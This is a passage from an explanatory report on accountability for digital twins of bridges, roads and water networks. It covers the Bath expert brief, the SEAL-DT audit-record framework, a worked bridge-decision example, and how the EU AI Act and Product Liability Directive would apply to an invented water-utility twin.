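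The case study mentions no AI. It also names no sensors or live data feed, so it is unclear whether the tools meet the usual definition of a digital twin. In October 2023, the developers still planned to test them at an exercise day. The University of Bath now says the twin helps the council and emergency services, but no technical account or test result appears to be public.

Errors would be harder to find in this model than in the bridge twin. Each of the 60 to 70 trains that cross the bridge on an average day provides a new check, whereas a prediction about a landslip may go untested for years. Responsibility is also spread more widely. If the model shows a road as open and an ambulance meets a landslip, the supplier of the ground data, the developers, the council or the ambulance service could be at fault.

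### What the Bath brief asks for

The brief draws on an event for experts from universities, industry and government. Alejandro Jiménez Rios, a structural engineer at Bath, organised it as part of a fellowship project described in SafeDT's *Safe Digital Twins for the Built Environment*. The participants said the main risks were poor data, models that nobody checks against the real asset, overreliance on automated outputs and a lack of skills. They regarded these as systemic failures, not isolated technical glitches.

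The brief makes these demands:

| Who should act | What the brief wants |
|---|---|
| Government and standards bodies | Set minimum data requirements, and clarify legal and operational accountability |
| Asset owners | Keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions, and regularly check models against the real assets |
| Researchers, funders and professional bodies | Develop practical safeguards and the skills to use twins responsibly |

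The rules would be strictest where a wrong output could cost lives, cut off essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage.

An expert event is a reasonable way to collect concerns, but it cannot measure how often twins fail or whether the proposed rules would prevent failures. The announcement does not include how many people attended or how the organisers chose them, and it describes no case in which either example twin gave wrong advice. The central finding, that a twin is only as trustworthy as its data and models, is close to the organiser's earlier view. CoSeC's *Alejandro Jimenez Rios*, a profile from the planning stage, describes a twin's reliability as depending entirely on its data and assumptions. The finding is probably right, but the event adds little independent support for it.

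Much of the brief agrees with the Gemini Principles, which CDBB published in 2018 to guide how digital twins are developed in Britain. The nine principles fall into three groups. Purpose covers public good, value creation and insight. Trust covers security, openness and quality. Function covers federation (the ability to connect with other twins), curation and evolution. The quality principle corresponds to the brief's minimum data requirements, and curation includes clear ownership and governance. However, an organisation can own and govern a twin properly without specifying who can decide to close a bridge.

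The principles also don't specify how to show that a twin satisfies them. Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* describes a 2024 project that addressed this by turning the principles into assurance cases, for example with quality as the top-level goal. The brief goes further than the principles by making the rules stricter when a wrong output could do more harm.

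*Digital Innovation in Product Safety* (Irwin, Rooke and Rao, 2024), a study for the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), is more cautious about new rules. It draws on a literature review and consultation with people from industry, academia, government and product-testing bodies. They generally wanted standards, but warned that poor decisions made too early could hold the technology back. OPSS's *Digital Twins role in the future of product safety* (2026) adds that twins will not replace physical testing. OPSS released the 2024 study in July 2026, 21 months after its cover date, so some of its account of the market may be out of date.

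The two documents conflict less than they seem to, because the OPSS study mainly concerns consumer products such as boilers. Digital twins of these products are still rare, and manufacturers can test many identical units. A bridge owner has only one of each bridge and cannot load it until it breaks, so there is more reason to require good data from the start.

Irwin and colleagues also report that companies hesitate to share data and designs because competitors might copy them. This matters for accountability because a bridge owner may be unable to store a copy of a supplier's model. Piernot argues more generally, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, that the organisation that has to explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

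### What an audit record has to keep apart

Even a detailed audit record can mislead investigators if it mixes what happened with what the software assumed. *SEAL-DT*, the security framework published in October 2026, therefore separates six kinds of information. One of its test scenarios, in which someone sends forged requests to a traffic signal, illustrates them.

| Kind of information | In the traffic-signal scenario |
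|---|---|
| Physical event | A transmitter sends three forged requests |
| Observation | A roadside receiver logs three messages with untrusted credentials |
| Accepted twin state | The twin shows the signal as unchanged |
| Authorised decision | The software may drop the messages, and does |
| Evidence | Stored copies of the messages, the checks and the decision |
| Claim | Three forged requests arrived and none affected the signal |

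*SEAL-DT* requires claims to rest only on the evidence, so if the receiver misses all three messages, the twin must not report an attack. It also requires separate records of the action requested and the action taken, because a request can fail or a safety rule can block it.

Each piece of evidence gets a hash, a short code calculated from its file. Altering the file changes the hash, so a hash can reveal tampering after storage, but it can't show that the original sensor reading was correct.

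*SEAL-DT* also sets out ten things that should be declared about every twin, including how current its information is and exactly which object it represents. Even the object's identity can be unclear. Febrianto and colleagues call the Stafford bridge Intersection Bridge 20A, while Bull and colleagues write about IB5. The location and dimensions suggest that these are the same bridge, but an investigator should not have to infer that.

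### How the developers tested SEAL-DT

The developers simulated five scenarios. Besides the traffic signal, they modelled the detection of unknown wireless devices in a public place, an attack on an industrial tank, a break-in at a smart home and a compromised patient monitor in a hospital. They ran 52 variations, including lost data and failed services, and all of them behaved as the developers had specified. All 114 software tests also passed.

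The traffic-signal results show why it helps to separate detection from control. When the attacker sent 50 forged messages at once, the receiving queue overflowed and the software detected only three. None of the 50 changed the signal, because the controller accepts only requests that have passed the security checks. Across 100 runs with varied conditions, the software detected an average of 28% of the attacks, and again none affected the signal.

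The smart-home scenario is the closest to an accident investigation. The software recovered all five relevant events from the stored evidence, but it proposed ten candidates to do so. In the worst case, clock errors increased the uncertainty about when an event happened from about 4 seconds to 60. On a bridge with two tracks, a one-minute error could link a strain reading to the wrong train.

The developers then removed one rule at a time. A twin that had access to the simulator's hidden facts reported attacks that no sensor had observed. One that treated requests as completed actions disconnected an essential patient monitor that had no backup. Another kept making strong claims after someone had tampered with the evidence. This confirms that the rules do what the developers intended, but the results were almost certain because each twin lacked the rule that prevents its error.

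All the data were synthetic, and the project that designed the framework also wrote the tests. The attack detectors used fixed rules instead of trained AI models, and none of the scenarios involved damage to a bridge or a road. The tests therefore show that software can keep such records consistently, but not that real investigators would find them sufficient.

### A decision to keep a bridge open

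Suppose a twin monitors an ageing railway bridge. At 14:05, a passenger train crosses, and one sensor records a peak of 120 microstrain. The twin had predicted 60, with a typical error of 8, so ordinary variation can't explain the difference. The likely cause is a faulty sensor or a damaged girder. The duty engineer follows the twin's recommendation to keep the bridge open. Four days later, an inspector finds a crack.

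The table shows what a good record would contain and what investigators could not establish if one item were missing.

| Item | Entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 120 microstrain at 14:05, with the raw signal, train speed and temperature | Was the instrument faulty, and should someone have repaired it? |
| Accepted twin state | Reading excluded as a sensor fault, girder still listed as sound | Did the software discard the reading, or did it never arrive? |
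| Model version | Version 4.1, with its settings | Was this advice what the approved model should have produced? |
| Recommendation and uncertainty | Keep the bridge open and inspect within two days; 5% chance of damage, range 1% to 20% | Did the engineer follow the advice or overrule it, and did they know the risk? |
| Decision | Duty engineer, by name, approved both parts at 14:20 | Who decided, and did they have the authority to close the bridge? |
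| Action | Trains kept running; inspector arrived after four days | Did someone fail to carry out the decision? |

The recorded measurement has to include the raw signal. Bull and colleagues set the strain to zero at the start of each crossing, which makes trains easy to compare but would also remove any permanent stretch in the girder that occurred between trains. An investigator with only the processed data could not look for that stretch.

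The model version matters because the same reading can produce very different advice. Suppose version 4.1 assumes that, per million crossings, a sensor fault causes such a reading 10 times and new damage causes one 0.5 times. It calculates:

chance of damage = 0.5 / (0.5 + 10) ≈ 5%

The range of 1% to 20% comes from fault rates between 50 and 2 per million. After the accident, technicians replace the sensors, and the developers release version 4.2, which assumes only one fault per million:

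chance of damage = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 33%

If nobody recorded which model version the engineer used, investigators might rerun the case on version 4.2 and conclude that the engineer had ignored a one-in-three chance of damage, when the figure the engineer saw was 5%. A later model could also make bad advice look reasonable.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins*, Srivastava and Bunge (2026) argue that a city that finds an error in its drainage map after a flood should correct the map but also preserve the version it used. The Isle of Wight council would face the same problem if it corrected an erosion map after a landslip. Srivastava and Bunge also recommend writing a "decision receipt" at the time of the decision, while the reasons are still clear. A receipt written after an accident could easily include doubts that nobody had when the decision was made.

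Even the full record would prove only that a sensor reported 120 microstrain and that an inspector found a crack four days later, not that the girder was already cracked at 14:05. The crack may have caused the reading, or a faulty sensor may have raised a false alarm shortly before the girder cracked. In *SEAL-DT*'s terms, the statement that the girder was already cracked is a claim, and it would need further evidence, such as an examination of the crack surface.

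### When the approver cannot check the advice

The record names the duty engineer, but whether it is fair to hold the engineer responsible depends on what the engineer could have done in the 15 minutes before approving the advice. On the Stafford bridge, sensors sit a metre apart along the main beams. If the invented bridge had the same layout, the engineer could have compared the reading with those from neighbouring sensors, since a serious loss of stiffness would probably have affected several of them. But if the dashboard displayed only "keep open" and a 5% risk, the engineer had no readings to compare. The engineer could have waited for another train, but that train would have had to cross a bridge that might be damaged.

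It is fair to expect engineers to refuse to approve a digital twin's advice when they can't check it, provided they have the authority to close the bridge and their employer accepts the delays that follow. This is much less fair if they have to clear dozens of alerts per shift and managers question every closure. In that case, the people who designed the approval process and those who chose what the dashboard would show share responsibility for the decision with the engineer.

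A record of mostly correct approvals does not show that the approver checks the recommendations. Suppose an engineer receives 200 recommendations a year to keep a bridge open, and one of them is wrong. If the engineer approved them all without reading them, 99.5% of the approvals would still be correct. Automation bias makes approving without reading more likely, because each correct recommendation gives the engineer another reason to trust the next.

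Naming an approver also addresses only one kind of responsibility. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes professional accountability, legal liability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight for AI in medicine. For the bridge, the engineer may have to answer to a professional body for approving the advice. The other three concern who pays for the damage, why the owner relied on version 4.1, and whether a regulator should have examined that version.

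The Bath brief is therefore sensible to demand that asset owners keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions, but a signature alone would not meet that demand. The audit record should also contain what the approver saw, how long they had, which independent checks were available and whether they could refuse. Owners could test the arrangement before an accident by including some wrong recommendations in an exercise, such as the one planned for the Isle of Wight, and counting how many the approvers reject.

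## European law applied to a water-network twin

The University of Bath's brief asks governments to clarify who is legally accountable when a digital twin gives bad advice. Two European Union laws answer parts of this question. The AI Act regulates how companies build, sell and use AI systems, and the Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product. An invented example shows how they apply.

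A software company sells a digital twin to a water utility. The twin combines a hydraulic model of the pipes with a neural network that forecasts demand. It reads pressure and flow sensors, then recommends pump and valve settings that keep pressure low to reduce leakage. An operator at the utility approves or rejects each recommendation.

Pressure can also be too low. Engineers often express it as the height of water it could support. Suppose some homes stand 30 m below the reservoir, and the utility wants at least 10 m of pressure there. Friction in the pipes and valves uses up some of the 30 m, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the flow. The twin recommends a setting at which it expects to lose 14 m:

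Demand as forecast: 30 − 14 = 16 m

Demand 50% above forecast: 30 − 14 × 1.5² = −1.5 m

Below zero, dirty groundwater can enter the pipes through cracks.

### Whether the twin is a safety component

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. In water supply, this means AI that a supplier intends as a safety component in managing and operating the network. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

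The supplier decides the twin's intended purpose. A twin sold as a way to keep pressure safe is a safety component. If the supplier instead sells it as a way to cut leaks and pumping costs, whether it is a safety component depends on what happens when it fails.

There is a reasonable case that the cost-cutting version is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require a safety component to protect the infrastructure directly, and exclude tools that merely inform, support or optimise. They also take account of any backup system that would prevent the harm. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a tool that warns grid operators of possible outages. The Commission does not class it as high-risk because it is one precaution among several and a false warning does not cause an outage.

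That last reason does not apply to the twin, because a wrong valve setting can contaminate the water. The Commission also treats AI pressure sensors in water networks as high-risk. The operator's approval does not by itself exempt the twin. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement matters only as evidence that the AI performs a narrow or preparatory task, which may qualify it for an exemption. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects this exemption to be of little use for infrastructure.

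| Version of the twin | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| Keeps pressure above a safe minimum | High-risk, because of its intended purpose |
| Recommends valve settings to cut leaks, with no independent protection | High-risk, because a wrong setting could make people ill |
| Makes the same recommendations, but a separate device always keeps pressure above the minimum | Probably not high-risk |
| Forecasts the electricity bill for pumping | Not high-risk |

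The two middle answers are uncertain. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) in May, before the definition changed, and there appears to be no final version as of early December. The draft's examples are also hard to reconcile, because one grid tool that detects anomalies to support operators' decisions is classed as high-risk, while another that detects anomalies for operators to check is not. The draft acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

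For the twin to be high-risk under the draft, a member state must also have identified the utility as a critical entity, an organisation whose services are essential under a separate EU directive. As McCann FitzGerald point out, the same system is not high-risk if an undesignated utility uses it. This limits the number of companies affected, but contaminated water is just as dangerous to customers of an undesignated utility. A twin that used only hydraulic equations, with no AI, would probably fall outside the Act altogether.

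### The supplier's duties

If the twin is high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for its design. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, the Act covers suppliers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

The first requirement is a risk management process that covers the twin's whole life. The supplier has to identify foreseeable dangers, reduce them, and test the twin against limits chosen in advance. The dangers would include low pressure at high points, a sudden valve closure that bursts a main, and a valve that the model shows as open after a crew has closed it. The supplier also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as following the twin's recommendations while firefighters draw far more water than the twin was tested for.

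Training and testing data must be relevant, representative, and as complete and error-free as possible. They must also suit the place where the twin will be used. Records from a flat city would poorly suit a hilly resort whose population doubles in August. The supplier will probably need the utility's own records, which may contain few of the extreme days that matter most.

Before selling the twin, the supplier must write technical documentation covering its design, data and tests, and keep it up to date. An assurance case would supply much of the content, although the Act does not require one. The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form.

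The twin must also log events automatically, which would supply part of the audit record that investigators need. The supplier and the utility must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The supplier must provide the utility with instructions that include the twin's accuracy and known limits. If the twin's pressure errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m, the actual pressure will be below 10 m about once in every 740 times that the twin predicts 16 m. But a figure calculated from ordinary days would not apply to a holiday when demand was 50% above the forecast, so the instructions should state the range of demand over which the supplier tested the twin.

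Human oversight requires a design that lets operators understand the twin's limits, notice faults and override it, and that helps them remain aware of automation bias. If the screen showed the demand forecast and the lowest expected pressure beside each recommendation, an operator might notice that the forecast did not account for a festival.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The twin should cope with a failed sensor, for instance by returning to a safe fixed setting, and resist attackers who falsify readings or corrupt its training data. If it keeps learning, the supplier also has to deal with feedback, in which the twin's outputs affect the data it learns from. For example, taps and leaks run more slowly at lower pressure, so the network uses less water after the twin lowers the pressure. If the twin interpreted this as a fall in demand, it could recommend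 lowering the pressure again.

After the sale, the supplier has to collect and analyse data on how the twin performs. The supplier must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

No outside body has to check the twin before it goes on sale, because the Act lets suppliers of high-risk infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. Suppliers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes to a learning system if they planned and documented those changes at the start. The FDA accepts similar change control plans for medical AI. A utility that wants independent evidence will have to ask for it in the contract.

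### The utility's duties

The utility has to follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the twin in use. Several tasks are divided between the two companies.

| Task | Supplier | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Trains and tests the twin on representative records | Makes sure the sensor readings and valve positions it feeds in are suitable |
| Oversight | Designs a way to check and reject advice | Assigns trained operators who have the authority to reject it |
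| Logs | Builds in automatic recording | Keeps the logs it controls |
| Serious incident | Investigates and reports to the authorities | Informs the supplier and the authorities, and suspends use if the twin is unsafe |

The utility can also take on the supplier's duties. If it buys a twin sold only for cutting costs and then relies on it to keep pressure safe, that change of intended purpose makes the twin a high-risk system, and the utility legally becomes its provider.

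Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier then has to share its technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious suppliers will probably put such a clause in every contract, which could leave a utility without the information it needs to fulfil its duties.

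These rules give residents few direct rights. The Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for some other public services but exempts infrastructure systems. It also gives people no right to an explanation of an individual decision based on such a system.

### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply to infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

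A supplier that sells one unit before 2 December 2027 can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether regular retraining would count as a significant change. If it does not, a private utility could use an older twin for many years without these protections.

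Suppliers are also waiting for harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general duties into technical specifications. A supplier that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The legislators gave the delay in these standards as one reason for the postponement. Without them, the supplier has to choose and defend its own tests, and must also justify whether a one-in-740 chance of low pressure is acceptable. Even a general AI standard may not settle this, because it depends on what low pressure would do in a particular network.

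### When the water makes people ill

Suppose the supplier sells the twin in 2028 and sends the utility a retrained demand forecast a year later. On a holiday evening, the forecast is far too low. The operator approves the recommended valve setting, groundwater containing sewage enters the pipes, and several hundred people fall ill.

The new liability rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. A directive works through national law, and many countries are late in adopting theirs. Baird (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September and that 12 countries had draft legislation. France and Ireland were among those that had not published a draft. Where a country misses the deadline, residents generally cannot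 enforce the directive itself against a private company.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a resident to prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, whether the utility installs it or uses it over the internet, but information does not. The supplier might therefore argue that it provided only advice. This would probably fail because the advice came from running an AI system, which the directive expressly treats as software.

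The directive also counts water as a product. Residents may therefore find it easier to claim against the utility than against the twin's supplier, because contaminated tap water is clearly less safe than people are entitled to expect and they would not have to explain the twin's neural network. If both companies are liable, a resident can recover the full amount from either, and the company that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The supplier cannot reduce what it owes residents by blaming the operator who approved the twin's advice, but it can still dispute that the twin was defective or caused the illness.

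Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They cannot use that defence for software and updates within their control, so it would not help the supplier with the retrained forecast. The supplier also loses the defence if it fails to provide an update needed for safety. A court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning. If the utility substantially modified the twin outside the supplier's control and put the new version into service, the utility could be liable as its manufacturer.

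The supplier may still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A failure to allow for public holidays is very unlikely to qualify for this defence. Countries can limit the defence, so the outcome could depend on where the residents live.

### How residents could prove a defect

Residents cannot inspect the twin, but once they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence in a form they can understand. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The European Parliament and Council also list several situations where a court must presume part of the case.

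| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier fails to disclose evidence as required | The twin was defective | It withholds the forecast's test results |
| The twin breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The twin was defective | It lacks the automatic logs that the law requires |
| The twin obviously malfunctions in normal use | The twin was defective | It recommends closing every valve |
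| Residents prove a defect, and their illness is typical of it | The defect caused the illness | Sewage bacteria make people ill after pressure falls |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Experts suspect the forecast but cannot fully explain the network |

The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a burst main caused the fall in pressure. The last presumption matters most for machine learning. Under it, residents need to show only that the defect or causal link is likely, whereas national courts often require a high degree of probability. They can argue that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI works.

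The classification under the AI Act therefore also affects a claim for compensation. Missing logs can lead a court to presume a defect if the twin is high-risk, but the Act does not require logs for a twin that is not. Residents have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might have none left to disclose.

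### Losses the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim for their losses, although an insurer that has paid a resident may take over the claim.

| Loss after the contamination | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A resident's medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A ruined water filter in someone's home | Yes, unless they used it only for work |
| Bottled water for people who stayed well | No, because the loss is purely financial |
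| A café's lost trade | No |
| The utility's cost of flushing the pipes | No |

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The café and the utility may have claims under other rules, such as contract or negligence law, but would not benefit from this directive's presumptions. A resident's right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new period.

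### Medical and aviation twins

A twin that recommends insulin doses would normally be medical device software. The AI Act classes it as high-risk if EU product law requires an assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body. From August 2028, that assessment must include the AI Act's requirements. This route is stricter than the water supplier's self-assessment. The liability directive applies to both twins, but its preamble recognises especially high safety expectations for life-sustaining medical devices.

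Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aviation products. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The developer of an aviation twin would therefore rely mainly on those rules and on guidance from EASA. This keeps certification in one system, but the developer has to wait for updated aviation rules.

### The objection about cost and overlap

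Many companies think the rules are too expensive and take effect before anyone has explained how to comply. More than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause on enforcing the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Infrastructure suppliers received a 16-month pause. Overlapping rules are a reasonable concern for the water twin, because its supplier may have to meet separate cybersecurity rules while the utility follows others on resilience and drinking water.

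The European Parliament and Council accept that late standards made the burden heavier than expected. They reply that the AI Act covers risks that ordinary product laws may miss, such as unpredictable model behaviour, and that companies can add its checks to their existing risk and quality procedures. A product that meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

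The reply is stronger for medical devices than for the water twin. The Commission has to specify by August 2027 where equivalent product laws can replace some of the AI Act's duties, but this relief does not extend to infrastructure software that is high-risk only because of its use. On the other hand, much of the cost is for work that a careful supplier would do anyway, such as testing the twin on days of high demand and recording which version it had installed.

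Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants guidance on the directive's presumptions of defect and causation. At a roundtable in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that differences between national laws could fragment the market and increase litigation. Legislators justified the presumptions on the grounds that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do. That reasoning is persuasive for a neural network that only its supplier can examine, and the supplier can still rebut the presumptions. Guidance would still help, because the directive does not define "excessively difficult" and courts in different countries may interpret it differently.
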